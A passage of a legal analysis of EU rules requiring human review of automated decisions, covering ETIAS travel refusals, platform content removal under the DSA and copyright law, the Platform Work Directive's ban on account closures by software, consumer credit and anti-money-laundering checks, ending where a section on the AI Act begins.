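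The Court did not decide what happens to an adverse decision made without a proper review, including whether a refusal of entry based on an unreviewed hit is invalid or whether the authority must repeat the procedure. It also set no minimum time per file or maximum workload, so it can be hard to say when a review is too quick to count as one. The closest it came to addressing consequences was its ruling that national law governs the admissibility of evidence obtained under a national PNR law that breaches EU law, subject to the principles of equivalence and effectiveness. It would probably take the same approach to a missing review.

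It is also unclear how much of the judgment applies to ETIAS. Mohay points out that both systems screen everyone continuously, without prior suspicion, and doubts that ETIAS meets the Court's requirements. The comparison is convincing for remedies, because the Court based those requirements on fundamental rights as well as the PNR Directive. The ban on self-learning systems may matter less, because Frontex maintains that ETIAS will use "filtering queries" and no AI. Vavoula is sceptical. According to an unpublished report Vavoula cites by eu-LISA, the agency that runs the databases, AI could help identify risks by finding patterns in past refusals and overstays. If AI only suggested patterns and Frontex staff then wrote fixed rules, the system would arguably not be changing its own criteria.

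### Who is responsible for a refusal?

A single ETIAS refusal can involve several bodies in different legal systems:

| Body | Part in the refusal | Where a person can challenge it |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Specifies the risks that the rules must target | EU courts, under strict conditions |
| Frontex (Central Unit) | Writes the screening rules and verifies hits | EDPS, EU courts |
| Europol | Supplies data and contributes to the watchlist | EDPS, EU courts |
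| Member state that entered an alert | Supplies the data behind a hit | That state's data protection authority and courts |
| National Unit | Assesses the risk and refuses | Its own state's data protection authority and courts |

Suppose that Frontex writes a screening rule that flags young construction workers from a particular country, and the French National Unit refuses one of them. The worker can appeal in France, and a French court can annul the refusal. But if the rule itself discriminates, the French court cannot declare it invalid, because it is an act of an EU body. The court would have to refer that question to the Court of Justice. The worker could try to sue Frontex directly, but would have to prove direct and individual concern, the usual condition for challenging EU acts addressed to others. Frontex will not publish the screening rules, so the worker may not know there is anything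 to challenge.

Similar difficulties arise if another member state supplied the information. In *R.N.N.S. and K.A.* (2020), the Netherlands had refused two visas because other member states objected. The Court of Justice held that the refusal must name the objecting state and give the essence of that state's reasons. However, the Dutch courts could not examine whether the objection was justified, so the applicants had to challenge it in the objecting state. An ETIAS applicant might likewise have to bring proceedings in two countries to overturn a refusal.

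The division of work also makes it harder to say which missing check matters. If Frontex staff confirmed a hit without looking, a thorough examination by the National Unit may have made up for the failure. Frontex's check is much less likely to make up for a national official signing without reading the file. Frontex only verifies that the data match, so nobody would have made an individual assessment of risk.

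### What can a refused traveller do?

Karaiskou and Vavoula distinguish between remedies under data protection law and remedies against the refusal itself. Under data protection law, the traveller can ask to see, correct or erase data, complain to a supervisory authority and go to court. The traveller can also appeal against the refusal under administrative law, arguing that the procedure or the reasons were defective.

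ETIAS makes the first kind of remedy easier in one respect. Travellers can send correction requests to the Central Unit or the National Unit, which must reply within 30 days. This gives people outside Europe a single contact point, which no other EU database offers them. But Karaiskou and Vavoula fear that the Central Unit will pass requests to the National Units in bulk. They also find it unclear how a person can challenge a negative answer from the Central Unit.

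Experience with VIS suggests that few people will use these rights. Between September 2011 and December 2015, people made only a few dozen requests for access to their VIS data. A successful request also has limited effect, because correcting a wrong conviction record removes the cause of the hit but does not by itself cancel the refusal.

An appeal against the refusal is more direct, but the traveller needs to know why the authority refused. In *R.N.N.S. and K.A.* the Court held that ticking a ground on a standard list was not enough. The ETIAS form partly meets this standard. It identifies certain SIS alerts and any other member state whose negative opinion led to the refusal, and the official must fill in a free-text box with facts and further reasons. But some of the listed grounds are as vague as "security risk" or "illegal immigration risk". According to Karaiskou and Vavoula, travellers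 flagged by a screening rule may never learn that profiling was involved.

The form for visa refusals is worse because four of its 17 boxes could conceal a match with a risk profile, and the field for additional remarks appears to be optional.

Karaiskou and Vavoula propose that a refusal should name the database that produced the hit. If a risk profile was involved, the refusal should also explain the hit in plain language, without necessarily revealing the indicators. Finally, it should set out the facts and law that the official considered during the manual assessment. They derive this last requirement from the general duty to give reasons, and the Court has not yet stated it in those terms. It would be the most useful part for someone who suspects rubber-stamping, because an official who never opened the file would have to omit the explanation, copy a standard text or invent one.

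Authorities may try to withhold the evidence by calling ETIAS a security tool. Karaiskou and Vavoula respond that its legal basis is border management and that the Court's exception covers only state security. They argue that a link to terrorism might justify secrecy, but a general concern about public security would not.

### Could manual processing become a formality?

The ETIAS and VIS rules present the software as an aid to officials, but Gugliotta and Elbi (2024) argue in *Will AI “Subtly” Take Over Decision-making in the EU Migration Context?* that it could gradually take over the decision as caseworkers review and question its results less. Like the regulators, they hold that Article 22 of the GDPR also covers decisions in which human involvement is not meaningful.

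Karaiskou and Vavoula note that the regulations require individual assessments but do not oblige officials to include factual elements or use standard criteria. They also cite experiments in which people gave too much weight to automated recommendations that confirmed their own prejudices. Mohay adds that opacity affects the official as well as the traveller. An official who sees a warning about "illegal immigration risk", but not the reason for it, does not know what to check.

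The incentives in ETIAS could make this worse. An official who approves a risky traveller may have to explain the decision later, while a mistaken refusal causes the official trouble only if the traveller appeals. The Central Unit's verification may also make the hit look more reliable than it is.

The PNR figures are evidence that reviewers do not inevitably approve everything the software produces, since they reject five out of six hits. But the comparison with ETIAS is limited, because forwarding a bad PNR hit creates work for the police, whereas refusing an ETIAS application closes the file.

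If Gugliotta and Elbi are right, a nominal assessment would breach both the ETIAS Regulation and the GDPR. Mohay notes that the GDPR applies when a National Unit decides whether to issue or refuse an authorisation. A refusal that merely repeats the hit would be a solely automated decision, so the unit would need an exception under the GDPR. The ETIAS Regulation could not provide one, since it requires manual processing of every hit. Under the reasoning in *SCHUFA*, the hit might even count as the automated decision if National Units draw strongly on it. Travellers could then also complain against the EU bodies that run the system, although no court has yet considered that argument.

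## When must a human review the removal of online content?

EU law generally lets platforms remove posts automatically and requires human review only if the user complains. The Digital Services Act and the Copyright Directive both take this approach. The Terrorist Content Regulation requires human oversight of some removal software whether or not anyone complains. In contrast, the rules on borders and policing require a person to check an automated match before it has adverse consequences for anyone.

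In a fourth invented case, a journalist uploads a video that criticises an extremist group's recruitment film and includes short clips from that film and from a television documentary. The platform's software might classify the video as a breach of the platform's own rules, as an infringement of the documentary's copyright or as terrorist propaganda. The journalist's right to human review differs between these three classifications.

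### Complaints under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied to all online intermediaries in the EU since 17 February 2024, according to European Sources Online. It does not require a person to make the first decision on removing content, and recital 54 mentions removal "exclusively by automated means" (Council of the European Union, 2022). When a platform removes content, Article 17 requires it to give the user a statement of reasons, including whether software detected the content and what part automation played in the decision.

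Article 20 of the Digital Services Act requires human involvement when a platform decides a user's complaint. Users have at least six months to complain, electronically and free of charge, about a removal, reduced visibility, a suspended account or lost advertising income. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up. The platform must answer with a reasoned decision. Under Article 20(6), appropriately qualified staff must supervise that decision, and the platform may not base it solely on automated means.

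Each complaint seems to need some human contribution, because the ban on relying solely on automated means applies to "the decisions". It therefore seems insufficient for a manager to watch a dashboard while software answers the complaints, even if that might count as supervision. Recital 58 is looser because it describes complaint systems, rather than decisions, as subject to human review. A platform might read this as permitting spot checks, but a recital cannot override the article.

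The qualified person does not have to decide every complaint personally. A junior moderator could decide complaints under that person's supervision, and software could sort them and suggest answers. The DSA does not define how much the human must do. If the moderator accepts every suggestion without reading it, a court could borrow the idea from data protection law that a person without real influence does not count as human involvement.

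The Digital Services Act also does not define "appropriately qualified". A moderator who cannot read the language of the post is presumably not qualified. Under Article 42, very large platforms must publish how many people they assign to moderation in each official EU language, including for complaints, and what qualifications and training those people have. These figures do not show who handled a particular complaint. But a platform with thousands of complaints in Maltese and only one moderator who reads it would face questions about whether qualified staff had reviewed them.

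Some users have no right to this review. Article 20 applies only to online platforms, which distribute users' content to the public, so it does not cover private cloud storage. Micro and small enterprises are exempt unless they run a very large platform. The removal or suspension must also concern content, so a courier whose account is closed for suspected fraud must rely mainly on other laws, such as those on platform work. After a warning, platforms must also temporarily stop processing complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones.

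### Copyright filters and *Poland v Parliament and Council*

Article 17 of the 2019 Copyright Directive makes large content-sharing services liable for infringing uploads. A service without a licence avoids liability only if it made its best efforts to get one, made its best efforts to keep out works that rightholders had identified, and removed infringing content quickly when notified. Article 17(9) requires a complaint procedure for users whose uploads the service blocks or removes, and provides that decisions to block or remove uploads "shall be subject to human review".

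Read literally, this could require a human to review every blocking decision, even if nobody objects. But Recital 70 links the review to complaints, and the Court of Justice has described it in the same way, so the journalist would have to complain first. The phrase "human review" is more direct than the DSA's "supervision", but the directive sets no qualifications for the reviewer and does not cover suspended accounts or reduced visibility. National law supplies the details. Germany's 2021 implementing act, for example, requires impartial natural persons to decide complaints.

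In 2019, Poland asked the Court of Justice of the European Union to annul the best-efforts rules, arguing that they forced services to filter everything and would block lawful speech. In *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022), the Court accepted much of the premise, finding that services have to check uploads before publication and, depending on the volume and type of files, need automatic tools to do it. At the hearing, neither the EU institutions nor the governments supporting them could name an alternative to such tools. The Court concluded that the rules limit freedom of expression and that the EU legislature is responsible for that limitation.

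The Court nevertheless upheld Article 17 because of its safeguards, which it considered even more necessary when the interference is automated. The most important safeguard applies before any complaint. Services must make their best efforts to stop infringements, but Article 17(7) requires them to succeed in keeping lawful uploads available. A filter that might not adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content is therefore incompatible with freedom of expression. Services also cannot be required to block content if they would need to make their own legal assessment to know that it was unlawful.

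The Court treated complaints and human review as *additional* protection for cases where a service blocks lawful content despite these limits. So a service cannot justify a crude filter by having a good complaints team. The Court did not decide what happens if a service has no such team. Since human review was among the safeguards that justified the filtering, national courts have a strong reason to interpret their own law as imposing some consequence for omitting it.

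### Human oversight of terrorist content removal

Under one of the Terrorist Content Regulation's two routes to removal, a national authority orders a hosting provider to take down specific content, and the provider must comply within one hour. No human at the provider has to reconsider the order.

The other route concerns the provider's own measures. An authority can find that a provider is "exposed" to terrorist content, for example because it received at least two final removal orders in the previous 12 months. The provider must then take measures against such content, but it can choose which ones and does not have to use automated tools. If it does use technical measures, Article 5(3) of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021) requires safeguards, "in particular through human oversight and verification", to ensure accuracy and avoid removing material that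 is not terrorist content.

The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) describes human oversight as mandatory for automated tools. A provider might argue that the words "in particular" make it only one example of a safeguard, especially since recital 23 mentions human oversight "where appropriate". FRA's reading is better because the regulation exempts journalistic, educational and artistic material and requires an assessment of the material's true purpose. Software that recognises a recruitment film would not necessarily recognise that a journalist is criticising it.

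Even on this reading, the regulation does not require a person to approve each removal. "Verification" suggests looking at individual items, but checking every doubtful match and a sample of the clear ones might be enough. The complaint procedure in Article 10 does not mention human involvement. The provider must examine complaints expeditiously, restore content it removed without justification and report the outcome within two weeks. For platforms covered by the DSA, Article 20(6) of that act probably requires human involvement in these complaints.

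### What follows if no human reviewed the complaint?

None of the three acts makes the answer to a complaint void because software produced it. They do provide other consequences:

| Consequence | Digital Services Act | Copyright Directive | Terrorist Content Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinstatement | If the complaint shows sufficient grounds | Follows from the ban on blocking lawful uploads | If the removal was unjustified |
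| Out-of-court settlement | Certified bodies, non-binding | Member states must make it available | No provision |
| Compensation | Article 54 | National law | National law |
| Fines | Up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover | National law | Required, but national law sets most amounts |

The right to reinstatement depends on the content, so a lack of human review does not automatically create it. The DSA allowed the platform to automate the first removal, and a defective complaint procedure probably does not make that removal unlawful in retrospect. The platform presumably still owes the journalist a proper decision on the complaint. If the complaint itself shows that the video is lawful and complies with the platform's rules, the platform must restore it, whether a person or an automated system handled the complaint. The lack of human review therefore matters most in borderline cases.

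Under the Terrorist Content Regulation, the authority in the provider's home country can examine a removal order from another member state. If it finds a serious or manifest infringement of the regulation or of fundamental rights, the order "shall cease to have legal effects" and the provider must immediately restore the content. None of the three acts has a comparable provision for a missing human reviewer, though the legislature could have included one.

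Out-of-court settlement may be the journalist's most practical option under the DSA. The journalist can choose any certified body that handles such disputes, without first using the platform's complaint system, and pays nothing or a nominal fee. If the journalist wins, the platform pays the body's fees and the journalist's reasonable expenses. If the platform wins, the journalist does not have to cover the platform's costs unless the body finds that the journalist manifestly acted in bad faith. The body examines the removal itself, so the journalist does not have to prove that software handled the complaint. The platform can ignore the body's decision, but it must publish how often it implements such decisions. The journalist can also go to court at any stage.

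Article 54 of the DSA gives users a right to seek compensation for loss "due to an infringement" of the platform's obligations. Suppose software rejects the complaint on day 3, when a competent person would have restored the video, and the video stays offline until day 60. The journalist could claim the advertising income lost over those 57 days. If a competent person would also have rejected the complaint, the missing review probably caused no such loss. Article 54 does not address this causation problem, and national law governs much of the claim.

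A platform can be fined even if no individual has suffered a loss. National Digital Services Coordinators can impose fines under Article 52 of the DSA, and the Commission can fine very large platforms under Article 74. The 6% ceiling covers breaches of Article 20(6), although the act sets no specific amount for failing to provide a human reviewer. A platform that blocks uploads on copyright grounds is probably subject to Article 20(6) as well, which would expose it to these fines even where national copyright law provides none.

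Under the Terrorist Content Regulation, member states must provide penalties for breaches of both the oversight duty and the complaint rules. But the ceiling of 4% of turnover applies only to systematic or persistent failure to meet the one-hour deadline. Recital 45 says penalties should not encourage the removal of lawful material, yet a cautious provider may consider it riskier to leave content up than to remove too much.

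Regulators have begun to examine complaint systems. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users add explanations or evidence to their appeals. The following month Ireland's media regulator opened an investigation into whether people could properly appeal when X refused to remove posts they had reported. Both cases concerned whether users could complain effectively more than who decides their complaints. A July 2024 decision of the Amsterdam District Court is more directly relevant to automation. The court held that X had breached the DSA in its dealings with a user whose account it had made harder to find, both in the reasons it gave and in its contact point, which under Article 12 may not rely solely on automated tools.

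### Is review after removal enough?

The argument for having humans review removals afterwards is that large platforms receive far more content than people could check before publication, and that a terrorist video can spread widely while it waits for review. If humans review only contested removals, they can spend their limited time on cases where someone believes there was a mistake.

A human check at the start would not remove all errors either. Meta's systems flagged a video of a Pakistani politician's speech 45 times as possible incitement. Two human reviewers disagreed about it, and specialists then decided it could stay. But the Commission's 2020 impact assessment for the DSA noted that wrongful removals and appeals rose during the pandemic, when platforms had fewer moderators and relied more on automation.

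Later review may come after the harm is done. Writing on Verfassungsblog, Schwemer and Koivisto doubt whether it can correct that harm. Poland similarly argued before the Court that delayed content could lose all its interest and informative value. If the journalist's video concerns an election on Sunday, restoring it on Wednesday achieves little. Users get no review unless they complain, and the DSA requires "timely" complaint handling but sets no number of days. A settlement body may take 90 days, or 180 in highly complex cases.

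Some laws make platforms wait before restricting certain content. Since August 2025, the European Media Freedom Act has generally required very large platforms to give recognised media services reasons and 24 hours to reply before restricting their content under the platform's own terms. It does not expressly require a human to read the reply. Under Germany's copyright act, certain minor uses stay online while a complaint is pending. These include film clips of up to 15 seconds that meet the act's other conditions.

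The limits that the Court of Justice of the European Union placed on copyright filters address the problem before anyone complains, so they also protect people who do not complain. If software cannot tell whether the documentary clips are lawful quotation, the platform should publish the video and wait for the rightholder to object. The DSA requires platforms to apply their rules diligently and proportionately, but it does not expressly limit automated removal to clear cases.

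## What do the laws on platform work and consumer finance require?

The courier whose account closed overnight has a clearer rule to rely on than the loan applicant or the journalist. Under *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), the Platform Work Directive, a human must make the decision to shut someone out of a platform. If a decision infringes the person's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. Three financial laws also provide for human intervention, but they contain much less about the consequences of a breach.

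### Whom does the Platform Work Directive protect?

About 43 million people in the EU work through apps (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). Many of them are formally self-employed. The directive makes it easier for them to claim employee status, but its rules on automated management also cover people who really are self-employed. The courier therefore does not have to win a dispute about employment status before challenging the closure. A platform cannot avoid these rules by hiring couriers through a subcontractor, because Article 3 requires member states to give those couriers the same protection.

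The directive also avoids the argument about the word "solely" in the GDPR by defining automated decision-making systems as those that "take or support" decisions significantly affecting people who do platform work. Most of the resulting rights therefore apply even if an employee made the final decision with the software's help.

### A human must decide to close an account

Article 10(5) provides that any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a person's contract or account, or any other decision of equivalent detriment, "shall be taken by a human being". The article has none of the GDPR's exceptions for contracts, consent or authorisation by law, so the delivery platform could not argue that automation was necessary to run its service or that the courier had accepted it in the terms and conditions.

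The rule also covers temporary measures. A platform cannot have its software lock an account at 2 a.m. and an employee review the case in the morning, because the lock is itself a suspension and a person has to decide on it. A platform that wants to lock accounts at night therefore needs staff on duty. Article 10 makes no exception for emergencies, even if a customer has just accused the courier of assault.

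There is some evidence that automated account closures are often wrong. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. These are workers' own accounts from outside the EU, so the figures do not give an error rate for European platforms, but they suggest that the problem is not rare.

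It is less clear which other decisions are of "equivalent detriment". Blocking a courier from all shifts for a month presumably qualifies, because the courier earns nothing even though the account remains open. A slightly lower rating probably does not. Refusing to pay for a completed delivery is harder to classify, because Article 11 lists it among the decisions that require written reasons but Article 10(5) does not mention it. A platform could argue that its software may withhold a payment if the platform complies with Article 11 and the GDPR. That argument is plausible for one disputed delivery, but much weaker if the software withholds a month's income.

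Article 10(5) also does not specify how much thought the human must give to the decision. Article 10(2) requires staff who oversee automated systems to have the competence, training and authority to do so, including the authority to override automated decisions, and it prohibits the platform from dismissing or disciplining them for doing their job. Those conditions apply to the staff responsible for oversight and evaluation, but a platform could assign the closing of accounts to someone else.

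Even so, an employee who approves 200 closures in an hour is hardly taking those decisions. To "take" a decision means more than to confirm it, and the rule would achieve almost nothing if a click were enough. The reasoning in *SCHUFA* supports this reading, since a fraud flag that employees nearly always follow may already count as the automated decision under the GDPR.

Article 10 also requires platforms to evaluate the effects of automated decisions on workers at least every two years and to involve workers' representatives in the evaluation. If the evaluation reveals a high risk of discrimination at work, or decisions that infringed someone's rights, the platform must take the steps necessary to avoid such decisions in future, which can mean changing the system or abandoning it. Workers can ask to see the evaluation, which might help a courier who suspects that the same mistake has happened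 to others.

### Explanation, review and correction

Article 11 entitles the courier to an oral or written explanation, without undue delay, of any decision that an automated system took or supported. The platform must also name a contact person with the competence, training and authority to discuss the facts and reasons with the courier. If the decision closes or restricts an account, refuses payment or changes the courier's contractual status, the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, even if the courier does not ask.

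The courier, or a representative where national law allows it, can then ask the platform to review the decision. The platform must send a precise and substantiated written reply within two weeks of receiving the request. The article is titled "Human review", but its paragraph on review does not expressly require a human to carry it out. A court should conclude that one must, because the paragraph should be read together with the title. The Commission also describes the directive as giving access to human review of significant decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

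If the decision infringes the person's rights, Article 11(3) requires the platform to rectify it without delay, and in any case within two weeks of adopting it. This deadline can expire before the platform's reply is due. Suppose the platform closes the account on 1 March and the courier asks for a review on 10 March. The platform has until 24 March to answer, but it had to rectify the decision by 15 March. If it admits its mistake on 20 March, its reply is on time but the rectification is already late. It is therefore safest for platforms to check closures themselves in the first two weeks, without waiting for a complaint.

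Where rectification is not possible, the platform must offer adequate compensation for the damage. That rule alone might not cover the earnings the courier loses if the platform rectifies the decision by reopening the account after ten days. Article 18 also requires member states to provide a right to redress, including adequate compensation, for infringements of rights under the directive, and it leaves claims under the GDPR intact. In principle, the courier should therefore be able to recover both the account and the lost earnings.

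Article 11 excludes "business users" under Regulation 2019/1150, so some self-employed people do not have the rights it grants. That regulation sets the EU's rules on fairness between online platforms and the businesses that sell through them, and has its own provisions on reasons and complaints. A restaurant that takes orders through a delivery app is clearly a business user. A self-employed handyman who finds private customers through an app may be one too, which could lead to disputes. The exclusion does not affect Article 10(5), so if the app organises platform work, a human must still make any decision to close the handyman's account.

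### Is a closure by software alone void?

The directive does not specify whether a termination decided by software is void. The best argument that it is void rests on the wording of Article 10(5). If only a human being can take the decision, a platform that leaves it to software has merely switched off access, without any decision to end the contract.

However, Article 11(3) requires the platform to "rectify" an infringing decision, which suggests that the decision has effect until someone corrects it. The fallback of compensation also suggests that some infringing decisions will stand. The EU legislature can state expressly that an act loses its legal effect, as it did for certain removal orders in the Terrorist Content Regulation. On balance, the directive does not itself make the closure void. Article 26 allows member states to adopt rules more favourable to workers, so a national law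 could make it void.

The duty to rectify applies only if the decision infringes the person's rights. Suppose the courier did invent deliveries, and a competent employee would also have closed the account. The platform might argue that it broke a rule about its internal procedure but infringed nobody's rights. Article 19 gives this argument some support, because it refers separately to "rights or obligations" arising from the directive, so a platform's obligation does not necessarily give the worker a matching right.

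The better view is that the courier has a right to a human decision, because Article 10(5) protects the individual whose account is at stake and would have little force if the platform could always reply that the outcome was correct. Even then, it is uncertain whether the platform must reopen the account until a human has decided, or only get an employee to examine the file and confirm the closure. Reopening the account is more faithful to the rule, because a person whose account stays closed is still subject to the software's decision.

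The answer affects the courier's claim for lost earnings. If the closure is void, the courier could claim the earnings under the contract. If it is unlawful but still valid, the courier has to claim compensation, and the platform can respond that a human would have closed the account the same day.

### Enforcement

Breaches of the directive are easier to pursue than breaches of many other human intervention rules. Under Article 21, courts must be able to order a platform to disclose relevant evidence, including confidential information, and must have measures to protect that information. Unions and other organisations with a legitimate interest must be able to act on behalf of workers or support them. Member states must protect people from retaliation for complaining. If someone presents facts suggesting that the platform dismissed them for using their rights, the platform generally has to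 prove it had another reason.

Data protection authorities enforce the data protection aspects of Articles 7 to 11, with fines up to the GDPR's higher limit of €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. Member states set the penalties for other breaches, taking into account how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted and how many workers it affected.

### Which states met the deadline?

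Member states had to bring their national laws into force by 2 December 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so on time, according to a survey by the news site EUobserver, reported in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). Simet and Bacciarelli, writing the day before the deadline, counted three, leaving out Lithuania. Timing probably explains the difference, since ELTA's *Seimas pritarė siūlymams, kaip gerinti darbo platformose sąlygas* reported the Lithuanian parliament's vote that same afternoon.

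Even Lithuania may not have met the deadline in full. The directive required the rules to be in force, not just adopted, by 2 December, but 15min's *Nuo sausio* reports that the changes start in January.

The other states are at very different stages. Around ten had finished consultations or published work plans, according to Haász, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive. France's labour minister had announced that it would be late. Simet and Bacciarelli found no published draft in eight countries, including Germany and Denmark. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* that unions also warn that some governments plan to weaken existing labour laws. Article 26 bars states from using the directive as a reason to reduce platform workers' existing protection.

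For a courier in Germany, the missing law is a serious obstacle, since the directive does not bind the platform directly. The courier still has three ways to proceed:

- **The GDPR** applies directly. Simet and Bacciarelli report that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for firing drivers through automated systems, before the deadline for the directive had even passed.
- **Existing national law** may help, because courts must interpret it in line with the directive as far as its wording allows. A court could, for example, treat a closure without a human decision as a breach of good faith.
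- **A claim against the state** is possible if the late implementation caused the loss. The Court of Justice established this kind of liability in *Francovich* in 1991, but such a claim takes time and does not reopen the account.

None of these is as useful as a national provision that the courier could show to the platform the next morning.

### What do national laws add?

The new Estonian law obliges platforms to explain how automated decisions affect workers and gives workers more opportunity to challenge them, according to Деловые ведомости's *Работа через приложения по-новому* (2026). The bill for the law followed the directive closely but clarified several points that the directive leaves vague. It required a human reviewer to consider the substance of the case and did not allow a chatbot to serve as the contact person. If a courier worked through an intermediary, the platform and the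 intermediary would be jointly liable, so the courier could claim from either.

The bill also changed the awkward deadline for rectification, giving the platform 14 days from the discovery of the infringement instead of from the original decision. In the earlier example, a platform that discovered its mistake on 24 March would have until 7 April to correct it. This is more workable, but it gives the platform more time than the directive appears to allow, and a slow investigation would postpone the deadline further. The platform could rectify the decision by changing or cancelling it, and compensation could include lost earnings. The bill did not make a closure by software void.

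General employment law may do so for couriers who are employees. National rules on dismissal differ considerably:

- **Estonia:** under section 104 of the Employment Contracts Act, a termination that breaches the requirements of the law is void. An employee could argue that a human decision is now one of those requirements.
- **Lithuania:** under Article 218 of the Labour Code, a dismissal in breach of the statutory procedure is unlawful. The normal remedy is reinstatement, with average pay for up to a year of lost work.
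- **Czechia:** section 50 of the Labour Code requires written notice of dismissal, and the law disregards a notice that is not in writing. It is as if the employer had never given it.

The legislatures did not write these provisions with software in mind. To apply any of them, a court would have to accept that closing the account amounted to a dismissal, and in Czechia the lack of a human decision would not be enough unless the written form was also defective. But the provisions show that national law already contains the remedy that the directive lacks. The Czech model would be particularly easy to adapt, because a legislature could provide that the law disregards any closure that no human decided on.

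A self-employed courier cannot use any of the three. Two couriers who lose their accounts on the same platform may therefore get different remedies, even though Article 10(5) protects both equally. The directive's presumption of employment may help some couriers get the stronger remedy, since the platform has to disprove an employment relationship if the facts indicate that it directs and controls the work.

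### Consumer credit

For loan applicants, the most useful new rule is Article 18 of the Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225). If a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can request and obtain human intervention from the lender. The directive covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, but not mortgages or business loans. The national rules implementing it apply from 20 November 2026.

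Under the directive, human intervention includes the right to a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also express a view and ask for a review of both the assessment and the decision on the loan. A lender that rejects an application must tell the consumer without delay. If it used automated processing, it must also say so and inform the consumer of the right to human assessment and the procedure for contesting the decision.

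This right is easier to use than the one in the GDPR, because the assessment only has to *involve* automated processing. The bank cannot refuse a review on the ground that an employee made the final decision, and the applicant does not have to show that the bank drew strongly on an agency's score. The bank must explain the assessment even if another company calculated the score, so it will need enough information from that company to do so.

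However, the applicant must request the review, and the refusal stands in the meantime. Article 18 sets no deadline for the review and does not list the powers or training the reviewer must have. An employee who looks only at the same score and threshold would hardly be reviewing the assessment, but the applicant would have to argue this from the purpose of the rule. A successful review also does not guarantee a loan, because the lender may grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the consumer is likely to repay it.

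The directive requires member states to set effective, proportionate and dissuasive penalties. It does not void a refusal if the lender ignored a request for human intervention. An applicant who wants a court to order the review must rely on national law.

### Financial contracts concluded at a distance

Directive 2023/2673 amended the Consumer Rights Directive to add rules on financial services sold online or by telephone. The national rules implementing it apply from 19 June 2026. Providers must explain a proposed contract well enough for consumers to judge whether it suits their needs and financial situation. If a provider uses online tools for this, such as a chatbot, the consumer can request and obtain human intervention before signing the contract. Consumers have the same right after signing "in justified cases", a term the directive does not define. The human must speak the language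 in which the consumer received the information about the contract.

A customer who wants to open a fixed-term savings account might ask the bank's chatbot about withdrawing money early and get back a paragraph from the terms. The customer can now insist on speaking to a person, who must explain the contract but does not have to reconsider anything the bank has decided. A loan applicant therefore gains little from this rule. Consumer credit also has its own provisions on explanations, which generally take precedence.

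Here too, member states determine the penalties, and the directive does not invalidate a contract just because no human was available. But consumers usually have 14 days to withdraw from a financial contract concluded at a distance, without giving a reason, which may be quicker than disputing the chatbot's role. A customer who discovers the misunderstanding a year later has to rely on national contract law.

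### Money-laundering checks

The Anti-Money Laundering Regulation (2024/1624) will apply directly, without national legislation, from 10 July 2027 to banks, crypto-asset providers, estate agents and many other businesses that must check their customers. Article 76 allows these businesses to make decisions by automated processes, including with AI systems, if the systems use only data that the business obtained through its customer checks. It also requires "meaningful human intervention" to ensure that certain decisions are accurate and appropriate. These are decisions to accept or refuse a customer, end the relationship, carry out or refuse a one-off transaction, or tighten or relax the checks.

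The customer does not have to request this intervention. The customer has a separate right to an explanation and to challenge the decision, and that right would be largely redundant if a person became involved only after a complaint. The better reading is therefore that a person must examine the case before the bank closes an account. The article does not expressly state this order, and a bank could argue that a prompt review afterwards also ensures accuracy. But a later review would poorly serve a customer whose rent and salary go through the account.

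The right to an explanation and a challenge does not cover reports of suspicious activity to the authorities. This is understandable, because a bank must not warn a suspected money launderer. But some customers will therefore learn very little about why they lost their account, and will not know whether a human considered the case.

Article 76 sets no penalty. A companion directive (2024/1640) requires member states to penalise breaches of the regulation, but it reserves the largest fines for serious, repeated or systematic failures in core duties such as checking customers and reporting suspicions. Challenging the decision under the GDPR may be more direct. A bank that decided without human intervention would probably breach the GDPR's ban on solely automated decisions because, as with ETIAS, a law that requires human intervention cannot authorise a decision made without it. Even then, a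 court could not simply order the bank to keep the customer, because the regulation obliges the bank to refuse or end the relationship if it cannot complete the required checks.

The rules on platform work and finance compare as follows:

| Rule and date of application | When must the human act? | Who must ask? | Consequences of a breach in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform Work Directive, Article 10(5): 2 December 2026, through national law | When deciding to restrict, suspend or end an account or contract | Nobody | Redress and compensation for infringed rights; fines up to the GDPR's higher limit; no rule on nullity |
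| Platform Work Directive, Article 11: 2 December 2026, through national law | After a decision that software took or supported | The worker, or a representative where national law allows | Rectification within two weeks of the decision, or compensation if that is impossible; the same redress and fines |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18: 20 November 2026, through national law | After a credit assessment that involved automated processing | The consumer | Penalties under national law; no rule on the refusal itself |
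| Directive 2023/2673 on distance contracts: 19 June 2026, through national law | Before the contract and, in justified cases, afterwards | The consumer | Penalties under national law; no rule on the contract itself |
| Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, Article 76: 10 July 2027 | Before the decision takes effect, on the better reading | Nobody, but the customer must ask for an explanation or challenge the decision | None in Article 76; a companion directive requires national penalties |

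## What does the AI Act require, and whom does it bind?

The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) mostly requires people to supervise a system, whereas the rules on platform work and consumer finance mostly require a person to deal with someone's case. The Act imposes these duties for AI systems it classifies as "high-risk", and divides them between the company that makes the system and the organisation that uses it. Neither has to comply before December 2027, because an amending act of July 2026, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), postponed the duties. The amending act, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, is separate from the proposal to amend the GDPR.

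### Which systems are high-risk?

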